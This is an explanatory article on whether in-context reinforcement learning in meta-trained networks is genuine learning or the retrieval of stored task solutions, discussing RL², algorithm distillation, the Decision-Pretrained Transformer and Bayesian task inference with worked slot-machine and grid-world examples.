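# Is in-context reinforcement learning genuine learning or task retrieval?

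## What is in-context reinforcement learning, and what is in dispute?

In in-context reinforcement learning, a neural network earns more reward as it repeatedly interacts with a task, even though its weights stay fixed. The weights are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and a machine learning system ordinarily improves only when an algorithm changes them. Here only the input changes. It is a growing record of the network's past observations, actions and rewards, called the context. Few dispute that trained networks can improve in this way, but researchers disagree about the cause. The network may learn an unfamiliar task from its experience, or it may use that experience only to identify which of its training tasks it faces and then replay a solution already stored in its weights.

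### Learning with and without weight updates

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the outcome. The agent's policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in the light of what the agent has observed. Interaction comes in episodes, each of which begins afresh from a starting situation. The usual aim is to maximize the return, the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards counting for less:

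G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A task is one environment with fixed dynamics and a fixed reward rule, so moving the goal from the corner of a room to the middle creates a different task.

A standard algorithm gathers episodes and adjusts the weights so that actions which led to high returns become more likely. This is slow. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) noted in *RL²* that the best systems of the time needed nearly 40 days of non-stop play to master one Atari game, while a human needed about two hours. A network that adapts through its context can be much faster on a new task, but only after long meta-training, in which an algorithm updates the weights over many tasks. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe an outer loop that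 changes the weights across tasks and an inner loop that adapts within a single task. The inner loop of in-context reinforcement learning does not change the weights. A transformer, the architecture behind language models, rereads the stored record at every step, whereas a recurrent network compresses the record into an internal state that it carries forward.

### Two ways to train such a network

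One approach rewards the network for doing well over several episodes of the same task. Duan and colleagues called their version RL², and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) presented a closely related method at the same time. RL² draws a task at random and runs a recurrent network on it for a fixed number of episodes. The input at each step includes the previous action, the reward it earned and a signal that marks the end of an episode. The network's internal state carries over between episodes and resets only when a new task begins. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over all of a task's episodes.

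As *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a reward that runs over many episodes encourages early exploration, because the network can use what it discovers in the first episode in the rest. If only a single episode counted, training would not encourage the network to spend steps finding out how the task works. Duan and colleagues tested this in small mazes that the network saw from a first-person view, with the layout and the target fixed for two episodes. On mazes generated separately from the training set, successful runs took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. The network usually remembered where the target was, but occasionally forgot and searched again. More recently, *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) applies this approach to a language model, using games such as Minesweeper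 and Blackjack for training and others such as Mastermind for testing.

The other route is imitation, in which researchers record an agent's behaviour on many tasks and train the network to predict each recorded action from everything that came before it. Rewards appear in the record, but they do not drive the weight updates. Duan and colleagues also tried this on a small scale. On a problem with 50 slot machines and 500 pulls, their reward-trained network collected 438.9 coins on average, against 463.7 for the Gittins index, a classical method designed for such problems. When they trained the same network to copy recorded runs of the Gittins index, it performed as well as the index. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to imitate entire learning histories, from an agent's first random behaviour to competence.

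### Why a rising reward curve does not settle the matter

Papers on either route usually present a curve of reward rising as the context grows. An invented example shows how little we can infer from such a curve. Suppose an agent gets ten pulls on five slot machines. One machine pays a coin on every pull and the other four pay nothing. The paying machine is number 1 in half of the training tasks and number 2 in the other half.

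This training could produce two different networks. The retriever stores two solutions, "play 1" and "play 2", and uses the context to choose between them. The learner has a general procedure: try the machines in order until one pays, then stay with it. On the training tasks they behave identically. Both pull machine 1 first, then either stay with it if it pays and collect ten coins, or move to machine 2 and collect nine. Averaged over the tasks, each network earns half a coin on the first pull and a full coin on every later pull, so the two curves are identical.

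If machine 4 pays instead, the learner reaches it on the fourth pull and finishes with seven coins. The retriever tries machine 1, then machine 2, then goes back to machine 1, and finishes with none. Each failure is evidence that another machine pays, but the network has no stored solution that fits this evidence.

Training doesn't favour the learner either, because both networks average 9.5 coins per training task, the most any strategy could earn there. In their survey, Beck and colleagues explain that RL² optimizes for the policy that is best on the training distribution, given uncertainty about which task the agent is in. The retriever already has that policy for these slot machines. Beck and colleagues also identify poor generalization outside the training distribution as the method's main drawback.

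Some obvious checks turn out to be weaker than they look. Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the input of their 2016 networks and saw performance on slot-machine problems fall to chance. The networks therefore did use their experience. But so does the retriever, which has to know whether machine 1 paid before it can decide on machine 2. (Language models may not pass even this check: Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, found that false or missing rewards barely changed how much the models improved.)

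Testing on new tasks is a better check, provided the tasks are new in a way that matters. Duan and colleagues also trained networks on random environments with ten states and five actions, drawing new average rewards and transition probabilities for every task. No finite list of stored solutions could cover these. Over ten episodes the network earned 156.2 on average, compared with 150.2 for the best hand-designed method, although by 100 episodes it had fallen slightly behind the best of these methods. This result is hard to describe as replaying a known solution. Still, the test environments came from the same random generator as the training environments, so the network may have depended on regularities built into the generator's environments.

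Wang and colleagues showed in 2016 how such dependence arises. They trained networks on pairs of slot machines whose chances of paying always added up to one, so a loss on one machine was evidence for the other. The networks used this link and did about as well as the Gittins index on linked pairs, but the training hurt their performance on pairs with independent chances. Networks trained only on chances of 25 and 75 percent also did well on linked pairs with any chances. The networks had learned a procedure that carried over to new chances but broke down without the link, so they fall somewhere between the retriever and the learner in the example.

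### Four kinds of behaviour

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) classify networks by whether they improve with experience and whether they work on tasks they have not seen.

| Behaviour | On training tasks | On unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task memorization | Performs well at once, with no improvement | Fails |
| Task retrieval | Improves with experience | Improves only if the task is very similar to a training task |
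| Zero-shot generalization | Performs well at once | Performs well at once |
| General in-context learning | Improves with experience | Improves with experience, even on significantly different tasks |

Kirsch and colleagues use "task identification" for what the table calls task retrieval. They studied image classification, where the network receives labelled examples and predicts the next label. This involves no rewards or exploration, but the table's categories carry over easily to reinforcement learning.

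The slot machines illustrate all four. Suppose the carpet in front of the machines is blue whenever machine 1 pays and red whenever machine 2 does. A network can memorize which colour goes with which machine and win from the first pull, but it won't know which machine to choose if the carpet is green. Suppose instead that a lamp lights up above the paying machine. A network that goes to the lamp will win at once even on machine 4, but it hasn't learned from experience either. The difference between retrieval and general learning matters only when there are no such cues and the network has to try the machines. A good test environment therefore hides the task from view. Laskin and colleagues chose environments in which the agent could not easily identify the task from its observations and had to infer it from reward.

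Under this classification, flat, high performance on training tasks suggests memorization or zero-shot generalization, and a rising curve rules out both. Only performance on unseen tasks can distinguish retrieval from general in-context learning. The border between those two is vague because "very similar" and "significantly different" are matters of degree, and Kirsch and colleagues do not specify where one becomes the other. In their experiments, the number of training tasks largely determined which behaviour a network acquired.

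### The case for learning and the case for retrieval

Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) put the case for genuine learning most strongly in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that networks with frozen weights improve on test tasks that can differ drastically from the training tasks, so memory of the training tasks cannot explain the improvement. The only plausible explanation, in their view, is that the network carries out some reinforcement learning process as it computes its output. Kirsch and colleagues (2023) provide further support in *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, which reports agents that adapted in context to robot-control problems absent from their meta-training, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

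Sceptics reply that most of the "new" test tasks closely resemble the training tasks. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* that the usual benchmarks are either very simple or vary only surface features of a single environment, such as its visual textures or the position of a goal, while the dynamics stay the same. Many studies also train on fewer than 1,000 distinct tasks. A room of 9 by 9 squares has only 81 possible goals, so a network could memorise a route to each and use the context only to find out which one is rewarded. These sceptics expect learning in context from sufficiently varied training, but only "task recognition" from anything less.

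Tests on tasks less like those in training have given mixed results. *Vintix* (2025) describes a model trained on 87 tasks that could not yet handle significantly new ones. It did improve by trial and error on some of them, and on one, unlocking a door, it reached 47 percent of an expert's score. Both those who see genuine learning and those who doubt it can reasonably cite this result, because the model improved but fell well short of the expert.

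It therefore matters what a given paper means by "out-of-distribution", because the term covers both tasks that training would rarely produce and tasks that it would never produce. Wang, Chandra and Zhang support their argument with an example from Laskin and colleagues, who trained on ten slot machines where the reward lay under the odd-numbered machines 95 percent of the time, and then reversed the proportion for the test. The even-numbered machines had still held the reward in the other 5 percent of training, so a retriever could have stored solutions for them. In the five-machine example, this is equivalent to machine 4 having occasionally held the reward during training, so the learner and the retriever could both have found it in the test.

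## What did algorithm distillation show, and could a simpler rule explain it?

The odd and even slot machines come from the paper that named in-context reinforcement learning. Laskin and colleagues used them as a clean first test before harder problems, where an agent had to find hidden places in rooms and mazes. They concluded that a transformer can learn a reinforcement learning algorithm by imitation and then run it on new tasks without changing its weights. However, a simpler rule also fits most of their results.

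### How algorithm distillation works

Algorithm distillation starts from an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, called the source algorithm. Researchers run it on many randomly drawn tasks, with a fresh agent each time, and save each agent's learning history.

They then train a transformer on these histories by minimizing the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions:

L(θ) = − Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ( aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ | hₜ₋₁⁽ⁿ⁾, oₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ )

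θ is the network's weights, n indexes the learning histories, and t indexes the steps within each. hₜ₋₁ is everything in the history up to the previous step, oₜ is the current observation, and aₜ is the action the source algorithm took. A step adds about 0.1 to the loss if the network gave that action a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave it a probability of 0.1. The formula weights every step equally, however successful the action was, so predicting the source algorithm's early mistakes counts as much as predicting its later successes.

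Improvement is supposed to come from the order of the data. The source algorithm moves almost at random early in a history and heads straight for the reward late in it. To predict its actions at both stages, the network has to infer from the preceding record how much the source algorithm has learned, then predict its next actions, which are on average slightly better than its last ones. Laskin and colleagues call this step a policy improvement operator. When the network later acts for itself, its own actions enter the context, so each new prediction can build on slightly better behaviour than the last.

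In the final stage, the network starts a test task with an empty context. It chooses an action, the environment returns a reward and a new observation, and all three join the context. Once the context is full, the oldest steps drop out. Laskin and colleagues trained five networks for each experiment and tested each one in 20 runs of up to 1,000 episodes.

### Hidden goals in rooms and mazes

In the simplest of these environments, Dark Room, the agent moves around a 9-by-9 grid and observes only its own coordinates. One square is the goal, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends there. Each episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent always starts at the centre. A harder version enlarges the grid to 17 by 17 and gives the reward only once per episode.

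Dark Key-to-Door adds a second stage. The agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, and is rewarded once for each. It starts every episode from a random square. Since the key and the door can each be in any of 81 places, there are 81 × 81 = 6,561 tasks. The third environment, Watermaze, is three-dimensional. The agent sees small, first-person colour images and looks for a hidden platform that can be anywhere in the maze, with only the wall patterns to guide it.

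Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 learning histories for each of the Dark environments and 4,000 for Watermaze. They used RL², the reward-trained method, as an approximate upper limit after training it for a billion steps. The imitating network matched RL² in the Dark environments and came within 13 percent of it in Watermaze. It also needed fewer steps on a new task than the source algorithm did.

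The main evidence of generalization comes from Dark Key-to-Door, where the network came close to the best possible score although training had covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 tasks. Most of the test tasks were therefore new, but they mainly combined familiar squares in new ways. Each task is defined by one square for the key and one for the door. If training included close to 2,000 random pairs, each square held the key in roughly two dozen of them and the door in about as many.

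### Why expert data and short contexts fail

Laskin and colleagues also tested how much the learning histories matter by training a second network only on the behaviour of agents that had already mastered their tasks, a method they call expert distillation. This network had the same design and the same long context as the first. Its reward stayed flat or fell in both versions of Dark Room and in Watermaze. Its reward rose slightly in Dark Key-to-Door, where the random starting square was sometimes next to the key. Laskin and colleagues attribute the failure to the absence of searching in the data. Experts already know where to go, so the network had no examples of what to do when the goal is unknown.

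They also tested both networks with a context already filled with episodes from the source algorithm's own training on a test goal. These episodes ranged from near-random to near-expert behaviour. The expert-trained network roughly matched the performance in the episodes it received. The network trained on learning histories improved on that performance until it was close to optimal, and it got there sooner when the episodes were better.

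Context length also mattered. Signs of learning appeared when the context was about one episode long, but near-optimal performance in the Dark environment that Laskin and colleagues tested required a context of two to four episodes. They had predicted this, because a context that covers only part of an episode cannot show a policy improving from one episode to the next.

### A rule that would do the same

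Suppose the network has learned only to return to where the context shows a reward, and to wander if it shows none. In Dark Room the goal stays in the same place across episodes, so a single rewarded step reveals the whole task. The agent can reach any square from the centre in at most eight moves, which leaves at least a dozen rewarded steps in every later episode. It doesn't need to plan, estimate the value of its options or weigh exploration against exploitation.

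This rule differs from task retrieval because it requires no list of training goals and works just as well for a square that never held the reward in training. But it is much more limited than general in-context learning, because it helps only when the task is to return to a fixed place. A test on held-out goals can detect a network that chooses from a list of stored goals, but a network using this rule would pass the test and then fail on a game where, say, the agent must press buttons in the right order.

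The simpler rule needs only modest additions to cover the other environments. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent has to remember two places and whether it already has the key, and one successful episode reveals both places. In Watermaze, the agent must recognize where it is from pictures and steer in continuous space. Those skills are the same wherever the platform is, so the weights can hold them, and only the platform's position has to come from the context.

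Laskin and colleagues also say the network performs temporal credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions led to a later reward. But their environments require little of it, because the agent is rewarded when it reaches the goal, and in Dark Key-to-Door it receives separate rewards for the key and the door.

The finding about context length fits the rule too. With a context of exactly one episode, the start of the previous episode drops out of the context as the current one proceeds, along with any early reward. A context of two episodes always holds one complete earlier episode. A general learning algorithm would also need to see past episodes, so this experiment can't be used to decide between the two explanations.

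The rule's explanation of expert distillation overlaps with the one Laskin and colleagues give, but it emphasizes the rewards. Every episode in expert data ends in success, so the data never show a failure followed by a change of course, and nothing in them trains the network to treat rewarded and unrewarded episodes differently. The network may pick a goal position from training and keep going there. This would also explain why the expert-trained network maintained the performance level of whatever episodes it received, since it could follow the earlier route whether or not that route had earned a reward.

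An agent that follows the rule should jump from wandering to near-perfect play as soon as it finds the goal, rather than improve gradually. The smooth curves in the paper are weak evidence against the rule, because they average many runs, and sudden jumps at different times would also average out to a smooth curve. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2025) gives a better reason to doubt the rule. It reports that distilled networks inherit the weaknesses of the algorithms they imitate, mainly because those algorithms update their behaviour gradually.

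A slightly longer rule can explain this finding. Imitation also teaches the network to match the level of skill it sees, so a context full of clumsy play leads to more clumsy play, even after a reward. On this view, the network wanders because it is copying an untrained agent, not because it is really exploring. That is still more than a rule about returning to rewards, but copying an algorithm's slow pace is much easier than copying the way it learns.

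One way to decide between the explanations would be to train a network on Dark Room and test it on a different kind of task, such as collecting keys and opening boxes. Success would be strong evidence that the network had learned a fairly general learning algorithm. The Dark Key-to-Door result isn't such a test, because that network was trained on Dark Key-to-Door histories.

Moving the goal halfway through a run would be another test. An agent that follows the simple rule would keep returning to the old place until the last reward it earned there had dropped out of the context. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of tasks that change over time, similarly warns that histories from unchanging tasks may teach a network to keep relying on whatever earned high returns in the past.

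A longer memory would not settle the question by itself. A few episodes are enough when one success reveals the whole task, but not when outcomes are random and the agent has to average over many attempts. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) describes a network that compresses older experience into a recurrent memory. The network earned more reward than ordinary algorithm distillation in both Dark Room and Dark Key-to-Door, but in both environments a single successful episode reveals the task.

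### Histories without a learner

If the network copies a learning algorithm, it should matter whether the training data contain one. *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) used training data produced without a learning algorithm. In the grid environments, the demonstrator knew the goal from the start. At each step it took a random action with probability ε and otherwise headed for the goal. ε fell from 1 to 0 over each history, so the demonstrator appeared to improve although it wasn't learning.

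The trained network still improved over repeated episodes on 16 Dark Room goals that were not among the 65 used for training, and on new Dark Key-to-Door tasks. It could also outscore demonstrators whose noise never fell to zero. In Dark Key-to-Door, results were best when the noise faded over about 2,000 episodes per goal. They were worse when it faded much faster, perhaps because the data then contained too little exploration, and when it faded so slowly that the fake improvement was hard to see within the context.

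The grid data contained no reinforcement learning algorithm for these networks to copy, but they could have learned the simple rule. Late in every history, the demonstrator keeps going back to the place where earlier rewards arrived, so a network that has learned this pattern will predict its actions well. Better scores on new goals in these rooms are therefore not enough to show that a network has learned a learning algorithm from its data. The experiment does not prove that networks trained on genuine learning histories also learn the simple rule.

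*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a network on artificial histories made with fading noise, in a version of Dark Room where some actions carry a penalty. The network failed on out-of-distribution tasks, which the paper attributes to the artificial histories not following the course of real learning. This suggests that genuine histories contain something useful that fading noise leaves out.

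Histories from real learning algorithms have not been reliable either. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, note that networks trained on the histories of a safe reinforcement learning algorithm rarely reached the goal in a driving task. They replaced the algorithm with a scripted teacher. In tasks with a hidden goal, the teacher searches until it receives its first reward, exploring more when a higher cost is allowed, and then uses an expert policy to return to the goal. This is essentially the simple rule with a careful search added, and the researchers chose it because they want the network to learn this behaviour.

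The scripted teacher acts only on information that the network also has, whereas the noisy demonstrator heads for a goal it has not yet found, which a network that doesn't know the goal's location cannot imitate. A good source of training histories may therefore not need to be a learning algorithm in the usual sense, as long as the histories show how to search and how to use what the search finds.

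### Evidence from changes to the network

Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) built part of the suspected mechanism into the transformer in *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*. An induction head is a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and uses what followed it to predict what comes next. They added a ready-made version that matches recent states or transitions with earlier ones. On Dark Key-to-Door, the modified network came close to the best possible score after training on only 100 tasks, while the ordinary network levelled off well below it. They estimated that this was up to 27 times less data than the original method needed.

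Looking up what happened the last time the agent was in the same square is the kind of operation a return-to-the-reward rule would use. The large saving suggests that such matching accounts for much of the performance in these environments. This evidence is indirect, because an ordinary network may not develop a component that helps when researchers install it. Simple copying would also repeat earlier mistakes, so the network must still select what to copy.

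Changing what the actions do provides a more direct test. A general learner can discover the new effects by trial and error, whereas a network that only looks up the goal's position relies on its weights to know which action leads where. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*, Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2023) ran this test in a version of Dark Room where each action was a sequence of three moves. Ordinary algorithm distillation handled new goals, but its success rate fell when the researchers shuffled the actions or replaced them with unfamiliar ones, and training on shuffled actions did not help.

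Sinii and colleagues trace this failure to the design of the output layer, which ties each output to one fixed action, although we'd also expect the failure if the network had stored the moves and inferred only the goal. They built a network that instead represents actions by random codes, redrawn at every training step, so it has to work out from the context what each code does. It kept its high success rate even with actions that had never appeared in training. Imitation can therefore produce more than a rule for returning to a place with familiar moves, although the original design apparently did not.

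### What the odd and even arms can exclude

The slot-machine experiment tests the objection in a different way, because it has no places to return to. Each task had ten arms and 100 pulls. The source algorithm was UCB (upper confidence bound), which adds a bonus to each arm's average payout and pulls the arm with the highest total. The bonus is larger the less often the arm has been pulled, so UCB tries rarely pulled arms before it settles on one. It has no preference for odd- or even-numbered arms.

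Laskin and colleagues scored each network on a scale where 0 matches random play and 1 matches UCB. When the reward moved from mostly odd to mostly even arms, the network trained on UCB's histories still did nearly as well as UCB. RL² did well on the original tasks but worse after the switch. The expert-trained network did poorly on both sets of tasks, though it beat random play on the original ones, as it would if it had only learned to favour odd arms.

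Wang, Chandra and Zhang cite this result as evidence of learning in the forward pass, the computation that turns the network's input into an action. The result does rule out some explanations, since a network with a fixed tendency to pull odd arms, or one whose actions did not depend on its rewards, would have failed. If RL² trained on the same mixture, the result also shows that some exposure to even-arm tasks in training does not guarantee success.

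The two methods probably gave different results because a network trained on reward loses little by neglecting even arms, which were the better choice in only 5 percent of tasks. A network trained to imitate UCB has to predict pulls of even arms in nearly every history, whatever kind of task the history comes from. It learned to search widely as UCB does, and this remained useful when the odds changed.

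But retrieval remains possible, because even-numbered arms were sometimes, though rarely, the best choice in training. A network that had stored a solution for each arm would need only enough evidence to overcome its initial preference for odd-numbered arms.

That may take very little evidence. Sinii and colleagues ran a similar experiment and reported its reward probabilities. In 95 percent of their training tasks, each odd-numbered arm had a reward probability between 50 and 100 percent, and each even-numbered arm had one between 0 and 50 percent. In the other 5 percent, the ranges were swapped. The odds that the odd arms are the better group therefore start at 19 to 1. An arm from the better group fails to give a reward a quarter of the time on average, and an arm from the worse group three quarters of the time, so each failure on a new odd arm divides the odds by three. After three such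 failures the odds are 19 to 27, and the even arms are more likely to be the better group. With 10,000 training tasks, about 500 would have had the ranges swapped.

In their own results, the network with random action codes also came close to its source algorithm, Thompson sampling, when every arm's chance of paying was drawn from the full range between 0 and 100 percent. Training had always separated good arms from bad by odd and even numbers, a pattern that a ten-armed machine with unrestricted chances would show only once in 512 draws. The network also matched Thompson sampling on machines with 50 arms, although it had trained on no more than 20. It can't have stored a separate solution for the fiftieth arm, so it must have had a procedure for using payouts to choose among unfamiliar options.

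On slot machine problems, imitation can produce genuine learning, at least in a network whose design keeps it from memorizing the arms. The learned procedure may still be simple. UCB itself roughly amounts to preferring arms that have paid and continuing to try those that have hardly been tried, so a simple rule can be a respectable learning algorithm on this problem. The original network of Laskin and colleagues is harder to judge. A sharper version of their experiment would include an arm that is never the best choice in training but is the only one that pays in the test.

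## Why would imitation training produce task retrieval?

Experiments on slot machines and dark rooms show what particular networks did after particular training. For imitation, theorists can work out exactly what a network would do if training brought its loss as low as possible. It would output an average of its demonstrators' actions, weighted by how probable each training task is given the context. Whether this is retrieval or learning depends on what the demonstrators knew and which tasks the training data covered.

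### The ideal imitator

Imitation methods typically use the same kind of log-likelihood loss as algorithm distillation, as *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Let c be the context together with the current observation, and a an action. The expected loss for a given c is

L(c) = − Σₐ p(a | c) log π(a | c)

Here π(a | c) is the probability the network gives to the action, and p(a | c) is how often demonstrators took it after c, across all training tasks. The loss is smallest when the two are equal. If demonstrators went left 70 percent of the time after c, the loss is 0.61 for a network that gives "left" a probability of 70 percent, 0.69 for one that gives it 50 percent, and 0.76 for one that gives it 90 percent.

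Nothing in the input names the task, so these frequencies mix demonstrations from different tasks. Separating them by task w gives the ideal network:

π*(a | c) = Σ_w p(w | c) p(a | c, w), with p(w | c) ∝ p(w) p(c | w)

The term p(a | c, w) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in task w, given context c. The prior p(w) is the task's share of the training data, and the posterior p(w | c) is that share updated on the context using Bayes' rule. A task gains weight if it makes the observed context likely.

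*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) derived this result for prediction in general. Among training examples that share a context, each task appears in proportion to its posterior probability, so a network that matches these frequencies also matches the Bayesian average, without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. The derivation assumes that the network is flexible enough, that there is enough data and that the prior includes the true task. It also applies only to imitation. Wang and colleagues stress in their 2025 theory paper that training on reward follows entirely different dynamics.

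### What the demonstrator knows

In algorithm distillation, a source algorithm such as UCB chooses its arms from the record alone. If the whole record fits in the context, p(a | c, w) is therefore the same for every task, the posterior weights drop out of the formula, and the ideal network is UCB. Lin, Bai and Mei (2023) proved this in *Transformers as Decision Makers* as a special case of a more general theorem. Such a network would not have to identify the task, and it would try every arm because UCB does.

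The source agents in Dark Room, however, had learned from many more episodes than fit in the imitator's context, so an agent may head for a goal that the episodes in context do not reveal. The imitator's best prediction is then an average over the training goals that are still possible, which again requires task inference.

Imitating an expert who knows the task from the start creates a worse problem, which may be why expert distillation failed. If the expert always pulls arm 1 in half of the tasks and arm 2 in the other half, every training context that contains a pull of arm 1 comes from the first half. A network that learns this pattern perfectly will therefore keep pulling whichever arm it tried first, whether or not that arm gave a reward.

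### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by separating the record from the demonstration. To build a training example for their Decision-Pretrained Transformer, they draw a task and collect a set of interactions with it, which may be entirely random. They pick a separate "query" state and label it with the optimal action for that task. The transformer learns to predict the label from the query state and the interactions. The loss covers every partial record, from a single interaction to the full set, so the transformer learns to predict from both small and large amounts of evidence.

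At test time the network samples its actions from its own predictions, much as in algorithm distillation, but adds new experience to the record only after each episode.

Since every label is an optimal action, the ideal network gives each action the posterior probability that it is optimal. Sampling from those probabilities is equivalent to posterior sampling, an older algorithm known as Thompson sampling when applied to slot machines. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this as implicitly forming a posterior over tasks, drawing one task from it, and following the optimal policy for that task. The network explores without being trained to, because its draws vary while it is uncertain about the task.

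Lee and colleagues proved that the network and posterior sampling produce the same behaviour with the same probabilities, under the following assumptions:

- The network fits the training distribution exactly, and the training data cover every combination of record and query that could arise.
- Whoever collected the interactions chose actions only from what they had observed, without secret knowledge of the task. This rules out the expert in the previous example.
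- In tasks with several steps, the network also sees which states it has visited and which actions it has taken in the current episode. Otherwise it could draw a new task at every step, walking left towards one possible goal and then right towards another.

The version they tested on multi-step tasks leaves out the last of these, and they call it a convenient approximation.

The theorem leads to a guarantee about regret, which is the total reward the network misses compared with the best policy. For K episodes of H steps, in tasks with S states and A actions, the expected regret is at most of the order

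C · H^(3/2) · S · √(A·K)

up to logarithmic factors. Because regret grows only with the square root of K, the average shortfall per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. C is an upper limit on how many times more common any task is in the test than in training. If a test task never occurs in training, no finite C exists and the guarantee lapses.

Lee and colleagues also reported success in a case their theorem does not cover. They trained the network on 80 goals in a 10-by-10 Dark Room and tested it on the other 20. Given records of random movement that had earned 1.1 reward on average, the network earned 61.5. A reward on any of the 20 test squares is impossible in all 80 training tasks, so Bayes' rule yields no posterior. The network must have generalized from the training squares in some other way. According to Lee and colleagues, it took a direct path to the goal once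 the record contained a step onto it, as the simple return-to-the-reward rule also predicts.

### Three arms and two training tasks

A small example shows how much the choice of training tasks matters. In task A, three arms pay a coin with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. In task B, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. Each task makes up half of the training data, and the network learns to predict the optimal arm. It is then tested on task C, where arm 3 pays with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1.

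Suppose the network first pulls arm 1 and wins nothing. This failure has probability 0.1 in task A and 0.9 in task B, so the posterior probability of task B rises to 90 percent. The network will then probably pull arm 2, and probably fail again. That failure has probability 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, which returns the posterior to 50/50. Arm 3 is not the best arm in either training task, so the ideal network never tries it and earns about 0.1 coins per pull when it could earn 0.9.

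More evidence does not help, because Bayes' rule compares only the tasks in the prior. After ten such pairs of failures, the posterior is still 50/50, even though the record is about 3.5 billion times more probable under C than under A or B. Better exploration would not help either. An agent that believes A and B are the only possible tasks learns nothing by pulling arm 3, which behaves identically in both.

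Suppose that task C makes up 1 percent of the training data, and A and B share the rest equally. A pair of failures has a probability of 0.81 in C (0.9 × 0.9) and 0.09 in A or B, so each pair multiplies the odds of C by nine.

| Pairs of failures on arms 1 and 2 | Probability of C if training never included it | Probability of C if it made up 1% of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% |
| 1 | 0% | 8% |
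| 2 | 0% | 45% |
| 3 | 0% | 88% |

These are also the probabilities that the network will try arm 3 next. If arm 3 then gives a reward, the odds of C rise ninefold again. The network performs the same inference in both columns. Only the support of the prior differs, meaning the set of tasks it gives a probability above zero.

The share itself matters little. If every test task were C, the factor C in the regret bound would be 100, but about two pairs of failures are enough to overcome a 1 percent prior. Even with a prior of one in a million, C would be ahead after seven pairs. However, a network can only learn its prior from the tasks in its data. A one-in-a-million task would probably not appear in 10,000 training histories, so to the network it would be no different from a task with zero probability.

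### When identifying the task is learning

If support is what matters, a network whose prior covers every three-armed machine should handle task C. Suppose each arm's chance of paying is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The task is then a set of three numbers, and identifying it means estimating them. After one failure each on arms 1 and 2, the expected chance of a payout is 1/3 for each of those arms and still 1/2 for arm 3. Posterior sampling pulls arm 3 next with probability 8/15, or about 53 percent.

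This agent identifies its task and plays the best arm for it. It also estimates payouts from experience and prefers whichever arm looks best, which is ordinary statistical learning. With a prior this broad, the two descriptions refer to the same procedure. The agent only has to count each arm's successes and failures, so it doesn't need a stored solution for each task.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether real networks come close to this ideal. They trained recurrent networks on ten prediction problems and four two-armed slot machine problems, mostly with broad priors of this kind, and compared them with agents that solve the problems exactly. The prediction networks were trained to minimize log-loss, as in the derivation above, and the slot machine networks were trained on reward. Both behaved almost identically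 to the exact solutions.

They also fitted a map between each network's internal states and those of the exact agent. The trained network and the exact agent could each approximately simulate the other. The match between states alone is weak evidence, because it was often no better for trained networks than for untrained ones, but the match in outputs is more convincing. All of these tests drew tasks from the training prior, so they show that networks can learn Bayesian inference over a broad prior but don't show whether networks can go beyond that prior.

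Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, make the most direct case for treating retrieval and learning as a continuum. They describe the whole problem as a single environment in which only the task is hidden. An agent can then act optimally using only its current observation and its posterior over tasks. On this view, every good in-context learner infers its task, whether there are two possible tasks or a continuous space of them.

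The same mathematics covers both ends of this range. In Ortega and colleagues' dice example, the hypotheses can be a finite collection of loaded dice or every possible set of probabilities for the faces. Their most extreme example is a prior over all computer programs, with shorter programs more probable. An agent that could identify its task within that prior would be about as general as a learner could be, although the calculation is not feasible in practice.

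An agent that infers the task well can still explore inefficiently. Humplik and colleagues compared two agents that had to find a hidden target on a semicircle. One used posterior sampling, so it guessed a single target in each episode and went there. The other, trained on reward, swept along as much of the semicircle as it could, skipped the parts it had already searched, and found the target much faster. Training on optimal actions teaches an agent to explore the first way, because a sweep is not the optimal route to any one target.

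### Why a short list is still different

The distinction is still useful despite the continuum. A network whose prior is a short list needs only one stored solution per entry, like the retriever in the five-machine example, and no amount of evidence will lead it to a solution that is not on the list.

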